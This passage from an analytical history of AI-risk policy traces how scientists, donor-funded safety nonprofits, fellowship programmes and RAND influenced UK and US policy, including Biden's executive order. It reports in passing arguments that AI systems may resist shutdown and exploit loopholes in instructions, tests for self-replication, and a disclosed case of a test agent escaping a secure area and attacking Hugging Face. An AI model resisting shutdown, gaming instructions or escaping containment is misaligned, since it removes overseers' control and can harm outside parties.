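Bengio kept pressing for the demands that governments had passed over. On 20 May 2024, three days after the interim edition, *Science* published a revised version of the October paper. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, kept the one-third demand and said that governments' plans "fall critically short". It now also called for developers to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable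 limits. Companies already do this in aviation and medical devices. The change moved the burden of proof to developers, partly because the authors doubted that governments could quickly build enough expertise to do the testing themselves. They also wanted outside auditors to be able to inspect and fine-tune models from the start of development.

The University of Oxford's press release (2024) listed the authors' distinctions at length, from the world's most-cited computer scientist to "one of the world's most influential public intellectuals". Some of these have little to do with AI, such as Kahneman's Nobel Prize, which is no reason to trust a claim about neural networks.

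The timing also exposed a tension in Bengio's position. As chair, he has to summarize the evidence fairly, but he was campaigning for particular policies that same week. The many authors and national nominees limit how far his views can influence the text, but a sceptical reader would have reason to check whether they did.

### The dispute among the scientists

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was as well qualified as Hinton and Bengio, so their prizes were not enough to decide who was right. He and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto in June 2023. LeCun thought that language models lacked planning and an understanding of the physical world. He argued that nobody had a design for human-level AI, so writing rules for it was like regulating transatlantic jet travel in 1925. He also thought that being intelligent does not make something want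 to dominate. In his view, evolution gave humans such drives, but engineers would choose a machine's goals, build in limits and correct mistakes along the way. Mitchell doubted that a machine could be clever enough to defeat humanity and still misunderstand what people had asked it to do.

Bengio's testimony answers most of these objections. A machine needs no wish to dominate, because almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. It may also understand what people meant and still exploit the wording of their instructions, as a contractor might with a client. Bengio argued that people tend to close loopholes only after someone has used them, and that they might get few chances to correct mistakes with a system more capable than they are.

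These replies make a coherent case that the danger could arise, but they don't show that it is likely. LeCun's confidence in built-in limits was also untested, since nobody had tried such limits on a system of the kind Bengio feared. Much depends on whether early failures will be small enough to learn from, as they mostly were in aviation, and neither man had direct evidence about that in 2023.

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun were closer on when human-level AI might arrive than their public quarrel suggested. Bengio told senators that all three laureates thought it plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. By Bengio's account, Hinton believed researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients, while Bengio and LeCun thought something to do with reasoning was still missing.

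LeCun also feared that rules based on the risk of extinction would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team, went further that October, accusing large companies of promoting fear of extinction to hold back open-source competitors. Hinton replied that this theory did not fit his decision to leave Google so he could speak freely about the threat. This is a good defence of Hinton, but it is not evidence about the companies' motives. Bengio also worried about concentrated power and proposed requiring many of the licensed organizations to serve the public. He still wanted to restrict who could obtain the most advanced models, though, and LeCun opposed such limits.

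In the largest survey from that autumn, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 70 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. Hinton and Bengio were therefore not on the fringe of their field, although most researchers did not expect catastrophe.

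The survey's numbers are poor forecasts. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when Grace's team asked about automating every occupation, the date for even odds was 2116. The two questions are so similar that much of the 69-year gap must come from their wording.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may be unable to control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research, such as the argument that an AI may have reason to avoid being shut down. Learning these ideas may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them. Unfamiliarity can't explain LeCun's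 view, since he had debated the arguments with Bengio in public.

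## The safety nonprofits and the money behind them

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio could get attention because of their scientific work. The nonprofits that wrote the open letters, tested GPT-4 and advised British officials relied mostly on gifts from a few people who had made fortunes in technology to pay their staff. The money let those staff prepare proposals and get to know officials before most governments were interested in AI risk. It is much harder to show that the money changed governments' decisions.

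### Who paid

The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that mostly distributes the wealth of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began a programme on AI risk in 2016 and had given the field $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. That averages about $40 million a year, which paid for technical research, training courses and conferences as well as policy work.

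It increased its policy grants rapidly once ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, so some of the money came too late to have helped open the policy window. The earlier grants matter more to a claim of influence, because they supported people who already had proposals when ministers started asking for them.

Three American nonprofits produced the pause letter, the extinction statement and the best-known early tests of AI models. Their tax returns are public.

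| Organization | Annual income | Main donors in public records | Chief policy product in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $6.7 million (2022) | Open Philanthropy | Extinction statement |
| Future of Life Institute | $4.7 million (2023) | Vitalik Buterin, Elon Musk | Pause letter |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | $10.0 million (2023) | Founders Pledge, Effective Ventures, Open Philanthropy | Tests of GPT-4 and Claude |

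Two British think tanks worked less publicly. The Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts on what AI companies should do, and some of its researchers helped write a proposal to license the developers of frontier models. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, founded in 2020, advised British officials.

The Center for AI Safety, which got the heads of three leading AI companies to sign its statement, was tiny. In 2022 it had five employees and spent about $0.8 million, an eighth of its income, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit finances. The statement probably cost little, since it mainly took Dan Hendrycks's contacts and about a month of careful emailing. Donors paid for the organization that employed him, but a richer organization without his contacts might not have got the same signatories.

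ARC's donors were more varied. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists two grants, of $1,250,000 and $265,000. If ARC received both in 2023, they made up only about 15 percent of its income that year. Cause IQ also records $1,846,000 from Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs give to charity, and $1.5 million from Effective Ventures, an umbrella body for effective altruist projects. ARC did not depend on one donor, but most of its known donors belonged to the effective altruism movement or worked closely with it.

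### Three gifts that press accounts get wrong or leave incomplete

Press accounts in 2023 often mentioned $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety. The figure is correct for one grant. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) gives the exact amount as $5,160,000 and the date as November 2022. But three others bring the total to about $12.5 million:

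- $4,025,729 for general support in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023)
- $1,433,000, which Open Philanthropy recommended for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and research prizes
- $1,866,559 in October 2023, described in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant* (2023) as about a year of operating support

Tallies of this funding can easily count the same money twice, because Open Philanthropy recommends grants that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, often pays. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles tax filings, therefore lists the November 2022 grant as a Good Ventures payment in 2023. It also lists $2.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation over 2023 and 2024. That foundation manages giving accounts for many wealthy people, so readers can't tell from its name on a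 tax return whose money it was.

The exit grant makes it harder to argue that Open Philanthropy was steadily building the center up as a mouthpiece. Within five months of the extinction statement, the center's greatest public success, Open Philanthropy had decided to end its support. It gave no reason in its short description of the grant, so the decision is not evidence that it disliked the statement.

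Accounts of the Future of Life Institute's largest gift differ much more. The donor, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, gave Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him an enormous quantity. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) reports that he transferred coins worth an estimated $1.2 billion to an Indian relief fund in May 2021. The Future of Life Institute dates his "large and unconditional donation" to the same year.

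The tax data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* settle the size fairly well. The institute reported contributions of $670.5 million in 2021, compared with less than $0.5 million in 2020, so nearly all of it must have been his. It also reported a loss of $123.6 million on selling assets, presumably because the coins lost value before it could sell them:

$670.5 million − $123.6 million ≈ $547 million

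MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026) fits reasonably well with this, putting the institute's sales at roughly $500 million. The $1 billion in the headline is far above anything in the institute's accounts. Buterin had expected the institute to raise $10 million to $25 million from the coins, so the sales brought in 20 to 50 times what he expected.

The institute no longer had most of this fortune when it published the pause letter. In 2022 it gave $372.7 million to charitable organizations, and its investments lost another $150.8 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* show that its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million that year, and to $1.2 million by the end of 2023. These accounts may understate the money available to the institute, because they don't name the organizations that received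 the $372.7 million. A related organization also paid the salary of the institute's president, Max Tegmark, in 2023.

Campos and Schiff date Musk's $10 million gift to 2015, but the institute's accounts show only $2.1 million from all donors that year. Total donations since its founding did not reach $10 million until 2018. Musk probably paid in instalments or sent some of the money directly to researchers.

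### How the money turned into influence

The most valuable thing the nonprofits paid for was probably people's time. Kingdon thought persistence mattered more than a claim to a hearing or good connections, and people can rarely keep working on an unpopular proposal for years unless someone pays them. Beth Barnes's team at ARC could spend months working out how to test for autonomous replication, although no government had requested such a test and few customers would have paid for one.

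The donors also paid to train people whom governments later hired. They funded courses, fellowships and academic research on AI risk when few universities taught the subject. In the summer of 2023, Ian Hogarth recruited some researchers from the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, and the government had not paid for their training. Donors in this network also funded fellowships in Washington.

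Many of the grants came with few conditions, at least on paper. Most of the money Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety was general support, which the center could divide as it liked. The Center for AI Safety (2023) described its work that year as research, field-building and advocacy. Its staff could turn from technical papers to a public statement without applying for a new grant, which was useful in a year when political attention shifted within weeks.

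The Future of Life Institute was also a donor. It spent $16.3 million in 2023, more than three times what it received in contributions, and gave about 60 percent of the $16.3 million to other organizations. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) called the EU AI Act a milestone "that we helped shape through years of dedicated policy work". The report was written for donors, so the claim needs support from other evidence.

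### Jess Whittlestone and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The British think tanks relied less on publicity and more on regular contact with officials. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had worked on AI policy since 2018, first at two research centres in Cambridge. TIME reported that she spent much of her time in 2023 advising the UK government on the technical side of AI policy. She had also worked with leading AI companies on safety and joined unofficial talks with Chinese researchers.

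The centre reportedly also gave a presentation to No 10, and planned to second Whittlestone to the government for one day a week. The department in charge of AI had only one researcher with frontier AI experience when Hogarth arrived in June, so even a part-time adviser could greatly influence which papers its officials read and which experts they called. A secondment also gives an outsider an ordinary reason to be present when officials discuss a problem, often before they have written anything down.

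Whittlestone meets the tests of prior existence and access. She had worked on the subject for years before ChatGPT and was advising officials before the Bletchley summit. Her case is more informative than most because she also told TIME what she wanted from officials. She hoped the summit would move countries and companies toward accountability and oversight, "not just relying on pinky promises from companies." She had also encouraged officials to involve AI ethics experts.

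She got little of this at Bletchley. The government's testing agreement with the companies was voluntary, and more than 100 civil society organizations complained that the organizers had marginalized them. Some ethics specialists did attend, and she may have had successes she never discussed in public. But while officials listened to her about frontier risks, they did not grant what seems to have been her main request. Access let her explain the problem and perhaps refine the details, but ministers decided how much to demand of the companies.

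### What companies spent on lobbying

Companies spent much more on lobbying than the safety nonprofits did. In US lobbying disclosures for 2023, Meta reported spending about $19 million and OpenAI about $260,000, though Meta's total also covered subjects such as privacy, competition and child safety. The Center for AI Safety ran a separate lobbying arm, the Action Fund, because American law limits how much a charity may lobby. The fund had two staff, raised $718,870 and spent $139,139 that year, according to Cause IQ.

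The gap is narrower if research and public campaigns count too. The Future of Life Institute spent about $6.5 million on its own programmes and administration in 2023, about a third of Meta's lobbying total. This comparison understates the gap, because it includes almost everything the institute did apart from grants but leaves out Meta's advertising, research and public relations. Companies can also get attention without paying for it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak in May because of what their companies were building.

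Lobbying budgets don't explain well what got onto government agendas in 2023. Meta spent more on lobbying than any safety nonprofit, and its chief AI scientist thought fears of extinction were mistaken, yet the UK still held a summit on catastrophic risk. Money may have mattered more when governments decided whether to impose binding rules on AI companies. At the Bletchley summit, they chose voluntary testing over licences or a pause, which could have satisfied even a company that disliked the summit's subject.

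### The charge that one donor network crowded out other concerns

Laurie Clarke of Politico made the best-known version of this charge on 14 September 2023, in an article on the effective altruists and Silicon Valley donors around Sunak's AI policy. She argued that a single network had won the government's attention and pushed other concerns about AI aside. The following month The Citizens, the journalistic nonprofit whose investigation appeared in Byline Times, published its own list of connections.

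David Krueger, who helped plan the UK taskforce's research, had received about $2.3 million from funds linked to effective altruism, more than half of it from Open Philanthropy. He had also helped arrange a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant to Bengio's institute in Montreal. Paul Christiano was working at OpenAI and serving as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. By 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, was advising ARC, one of the taskforce's partners.

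*Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), in the political magazine spiked, puts the case more crudely. It argues that donors' money "bought respectability" for fringe ideas and that "the weirdos have captured Westminster." But it also dates the donations to the previous decade, so they can't by themselves explain why British policy changed within a few months. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the scientists' warnings better explain the timing. The donations do help explain why so many of the people ready to advise ministers had similar views.

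Donors can narrow the range of advice a government hears without giving anyone orders. Grantmakers tend to choose people who already agree with them about what matters, and those people then recommend colleagues from the same courses, workshops and forums. A minister may consult ten experts and hear largely the same opinion. Campos and Schiff cite other scholars' description of AI safety as a "near-monoculture", and trace this partly to the community's origins in rationalism, a movement devoted to improving people's reasoning. Campos runs a nonprofit in this field, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

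It is harder to show that other concerns lost ground as a result. Neither the survey experiments on extinction headlines nor Biden's executive order suggests that they did. The best evidence that they lost ground in Britain comes from Whittlestone. She told TIME that extreme risks were getting so much attention that she was "almost worrying that that's gone too far", and that British policymakers were neglecting inequality, disinformation, damage to democracy and concentrated power. She had spent years trying to get extreme risks taken seriously, so she had no reason to invent this complaint.

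Whittlestone was also one of the better critics of the charge. She had co-written a paper arguing that dividing risks into near-term and long-term was unhelpful. She thought that oversight and more scrutiny of technology companies would help with both, though she accepted that there were sometimes trade-offs. She also saw a conflict of interest that the charge about donors can hide, since many people working on AI safety were employed by the companies they might need to criticize. A think tank that refuses company money needs other donors, and there were few in 2023.

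The government answered a narrower question in a press release of 18 October, quoted by The Citizens, saying that Hogarth and his department were responsible for dealing with any personal or business interests that conflicted with his public duties. Rules like these can require an official to sell shares, but they are much less suited to a researcher whose past grants came from people with a strong view of the future, because he may have nothing to sell and no decision to withdraw from. The department could have reduced the problem by appointing more people from outside the network, such as specialists in workers' rights or discrimination.

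The donors' replies appealed to independence and to what would have happened anyway. The Future of Life Institute argued that Buterin's gift helped to guarantee its independence, which is plausible because he attached no conditions and had not expected to give so much. This answers the suspicion that donors controlled the institute, but not the complaint that its leaders themselves had too much influence.

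Some people in the safety community believed that the $30 million grant to OpenAI had sped up dangerous research. Moskovitz's side of the dispute, as Campos and Schiff summarize it, was that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money from someone else, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety. Effective altruists routinely consider what would have happened without a grant. If ten teams are already pursuing a line of research, for example, funding an eleventh achieves much less than that team's published results suggest, because one of the others would probably have found the same thing.

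This reasoning gives donors a partial defence in the case of British policy. If ChatGPT and the scientists would have turned Sunak to frontier risk without the nonprofits, then the donors displaced very little, but they also deserve little credit for the summit. Both conclusions rest on the same evidence, which is only moderately strong. The donors probably had more effect on who was available to advise ministers, and therefore on the details of policy, than on whether Britain took up the subject.

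### Funding and methods by 2026

By the middle of the decade, more donors were giving more money to the field. METR, the former ARC Evals, had income of $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It raised more that year than all of ARC had in 2023, when ARC's accounts still covered its theoretical research and at least some of the evaluation work. The Future of Life Institute's income recovered to $21.3 million in 2024, and about half of what it spent went to other organizations.

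Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving, increasingly shared the field with other funders. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, about three times ARC's income in 2023. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, its January 2026 announcement, lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences (the philanthropy of former Google head Eric Schmidt), and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

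A wider range of donors weakens the charge of a single network, but some of the new money comes from the AI industry. The Center for AI Safety received $333,333 from OpenAI's foundation in 2024, about a year after Open Philanthropy's exit grant. OpenAI's money was a small share of the center's income and is not evidence that OpenAI influenced its work. But a nonprofit that loses its main philanthropic donor may find company money harder to refuse. This matters for outside evaluators, who have to be free to publish findings that embarrass the companies they examine.

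Campos and Schiff also describe how part of the movement turned from quiet work with companies and officials toward public campaigning. The clearest example in Britain is ControlAI, a campaign group that began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024. Its staff met them individually and asked each to support a short public statement. The statement begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads had called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, so ControlAI was using the signatures Hendrycks had collected in 2023.

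Several MPs and their staff warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. The growing list of supporters probably helped persuade others, as it had with the extinction statement. ControlAI also found that raising the alarm was not enough. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what to do about the problem, and staff learned to suggest specific steps earlier. The group later argued for a ban on superintelligence.

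*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by July the campaign had the support of more than 125 British lawmakers, and that ControlAI was also active in Germany, Canada and the US. Even if all of those lawmakers sat at Westminster, they would be less than a tenth of Parliament's members. Signing did not commit them to any particular bill. Still, the briefings reached far more elected politicians than the 2023 nonprofits had, and any binding law will need a majority in Parliament, which advice to a prime minister's office cannot supply.

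ControlAI's influence is hard to separate from the effect of events. OpenAI disclosed that month that an AI agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked the company Hugging Face. Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, appointed an AI minister who would attend cabinet. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who led the campaign in Parliament, welcomed the appointment but did not claim credit for the campaign. She told Ahmed that success would mean formally recognising superintelligent AI as a national and global security threat, with guardrails, and investing seriously in Britain's own AI. Supporters who mainly want that investment may vote differently on a law from those who want a ban on superintelligence, even if they signed the same statement.

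## Advisers, fellows and RAND in Washington

The donors behind the safety nonprofits also paid for specialists to work on AI policy in Washington. Some took posts in Congress and federal agencies. Others worked at RAND, a large think tank that does much of its research for the US government. RAND influenced the part of President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 that required AI companies to report on their most capable models, although the White House was already preparing an order. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

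### Two routes into government

Few congressional offices in 2023 employed anyone who understood frontier AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped start in 2022, placed specialists in these offices and paid their salaries. It could do this because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress or the federal government.

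In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* counted more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing with Bengio and Russell, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon has placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices.

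The fellows had access, but how they used it is less clear. At least two attended the closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, and Open Philanthropy expected fellows to help draft legislation. Young's office told Politico that its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide said the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a semiconductor law. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with his plan to license AI developers. Senators' offices have a reason to play down outside staff's role, but Politico did not trace any clause of a bill to a fellow.

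Universities and think tanks can also lend their employees to the government under the 1970 law. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He used the law to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on records the Examiner obtained through a freedom of information request. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university monthly.

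Taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work in the White House, unlike that of the Horizon fellows, which donors funded. But the donors had also funded almost all of the center he came from. He became one of the main architects of the US limits on selling advanced chips to China, and later the White House's special adviser on AI. Matheny went on to run RAND. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, six days before GPT-4 came out, Matheny (2023) advised senators to bring more private-sector AI experts into government through short-term and part-time appointments.

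The grants from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures to these three organizations were large.

| Recipient | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million |
| Horizon | 2022 | $2.9 million |
| RAND, for AI risk | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
| RAND, for biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million |
| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million |

They add up to about $127 million, though the two Horizon figures may include some of the same money. About three-quarters of the total went to CSET by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. As in Britain, the donors had funded specialists before most politicians wanted their advice.

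### What seven companies promised in July

On 21 July 2023, 78 days after Vice President Harris met the heads of four AI companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises:

- test models before release, partly through independent experts
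- share information about risks with governments, researchers and each other
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- help outsiders find and report flaws
- develop watermarks or similar ways to mark AI-generated content
- publish what each system can and can't do
- study risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy
- use AI on problems such as cancer

The companies did not name the independent experts, set a date or accept a penalty for failing to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the seven companies, had already let the Alignment Research Center test unreleased models, so promising outside testing required little change from them. The promise could as easily have come from that practice as from what Shevlane and colleagues had proposed in May, so it is weak evidence that their paper influenced the White House.

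In the same fact sheet, the administration said it was "currently developing an executive order", so drafting of the order that followed had begun by 21 July. It also mentioned an earlier order against algorithmic discrimination, forthcoming rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, and a meeting that month with consumer, labour and civil rights leaders. The parts of Biden's order on civil rights and workers had their own advocates, some of whom had also worked on White House policy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and a critic of Open Philanthropy's network, had co-written the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

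### The order's reporting duty

Biden based the order's reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, so he did not need a new vote in Congress. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Secretary had 90 days to start requiring developers of very large models to report:

- training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it
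- who held the model weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful

Until the government wrote its own guidance on such tests, companies had to report any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. Self-replication is the most distinctive of these, because Beth Barnes's team had made it the centre of its work. But OpenAI had described that work in its GPT-4 report in March, so officials could have taken the idea from there. The clause required companies to report their tests but not to run any.

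The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, whereas the pause letter had set no numerical threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind could help someone design a pathogen. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer knows the amount before training starts.

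Owners of large computing clusters had to report them as well, if the machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for models in:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum speed, and at 40 percent of it the same training run would take about 29 days. The cluster rule therefore let the government find out where someone could train a reportable model in about a month.

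### What RAND contributed

Matheny had suggested tracking high-performance AI hardware in his March testimony, months before the White House mentioned an order. Jeff Alstott, a colleague of Matheny's who had also worked in the Biden White House, made more detailed recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, 41 days before Biden signed the order. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023) proposed security rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which Alstott described as several times more than any existing system had used.

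| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Report large clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced chips | Required such reports, at a higher threshold |
| Check customers who run very large computations | Told officials to propose rules for cloud companies with foreign customers |
| Require security for models above 10^26 operations | Required reports on security, at the same threshold |
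| Have independent assessors review models, and hold back unsafe ones | Required companies to report their own tests, with no power to delay a release |
| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Set up an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure |
| Check customers and screen orders for gene synthesis | Tied screening standards to federal research funding |

A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the order's cluster threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 chips, ten times as many as in Alstott's example. Officials also left out the most demanding item on his list, the independent assessment, so they evidently did not just copy it.

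The shared figure of 10^26 is precise enough to be moderate evidence of RAND's influence, but another specialist could have picked it, since it is the next power of ten above the largest models of the time. RAND's own statements are more persuasive. The Washington Examiner reports that in October 2023 Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and "a key executive action" that he expected from the White House the following week. As chief executive, Matheny had a reason to boast to his staff, but a RAND spokesman who later tried to play down its role still confirmed that it had made initial recommendations for some provisions.

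How much of the text RAND wrote is less certain. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cited a December 2023 Politico report in a letter asking Matheny for an explanation. According to that report, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4, which contains the reporting duty. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) goes further and says RAND drafted the final documents. The letter and the DailyAI article both depend on Politico's reporting, so they don't confirm each other.

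Cruz also overstated his case. He claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, but the order gave no independent assessor the power to hold back a model. He also wrote that it let officials monitor every company developing an AI model, but no model built by October 2023 had reached the order's general threshold.

On this evidence, RAND passes the tests of prior existence, access and textual overlap, at least for the reporting duty. It probably fails the counterfactual test for the order as a whole, because the White House had announced an order before Alstott testified. Without RAND, the order might still have covered dangerous models, but perhaps with a vaguer reporting duty or a different threshold.

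### The charge of covert influence

Politico's October article argued that Open Philanthropy's network was pushing Washington to focus on distant dangers instead of bias, misinformation and privacy. Days later, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in *Fortune*, said Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, a word Politico had not used. That word doesn't fit the fellowships well, because Horizon published its fellows' names and posts on its website. A better objection came from David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics. He thought Horizon's separate identity hid its connection to its donor, and that fellows should fully disclose where they came from.

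It is fairer to complain about the secrecy of one of Alstott's plans. In April 2023 he emailed members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations, a detailed proposal to license advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it "off the public internet". RAND's spokesman said Alstott had wanted it kept private because it wasn't final. Circulating drafts privately is ordinary in Washington, but it meant that opponents could not answer a proposal that congressional staff were already reading.

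Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the fellowship had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 weakens his claim about screening. It said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it added that the programme valued ideological diversity. People interested in catastrophic risk may think it small, but they are not a cross-section of technology experts. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls.

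Critics also saw a financial motive. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic while sparing smaller firms. Raji may be right about the effect, since large companies can more easily afford lawyers and testers. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, so the network was probably not promoting it on Anthropic's behalf. Moskovitz promised to give any profit to charity, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his foundation.

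RAND said that strict rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions, and that analysts could study catastrophic risks alongside other harms. Open Philanthropy had let Matheny decide how to spend both of its 2023 grants. In September he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. RAND had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and described him as financially disinterested. But RAND was advising on rules for AI companies, so it was still awkward for its head to take a role at one of them weeks before those rules appeared.

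The Washington Examiner raised a similar conflict in 2026, noting that Anthropic had supported the chip controls Buchanan worked on. The first controls date from October 2022, and Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration to defend them in 2025, so the timing doesn't suggest that the company was behind them. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper accepted that his ties to CSET did not prove that its donors had dictated his views.

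An AI researcher whom Politico interviewed in December 2023 distinguished between helping an administration carry out its own priorities and being the first to recommend them. The researcher called RAND's work an "influence operation", according to Liberty Nation, a partisan site. RAND did make initial recommendations, so it was more than a technical assistant. It was a policy entrepreneur by Kingdon's definition, which is not improper in itself. The problem was that so many of the available advisers depended on one donor. Zwetsloot and some of his critics agreed that this happened because the government employed too few experts of its own.

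### The rival lobby and the revocation

Politico reported in 2024 that IBM and Meta were leading a loose coalition on the opposite side, with the chipmaker Nvidia, AI start-ups, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They presented AI as a business opportunity more than an existential danger, and warned that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

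Several legislators became more sceptical. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now asked what harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI task force, called licences "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. The lobbying may have persuaded them, but a year without a catastrophe could have had the same effect. Lieu's question was also reasonable, and the extinction statement left it unanswered by design.

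Some opponents had their own proposals ready for a change of president. The Daily Herald describes a group of technology investors and executives around Jacob Helberg that had helped draft the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. Helberg and his associates were then preparing an executive order.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. The previous September, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finished the rule. Three days after the revocation, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, Trump told his advisers to review everything officials had done under the old order. The reviewers included David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto. Sacks was a venture capitalist who opposed most AI regulation, so critics of the safety network now had someone in the White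 House too.

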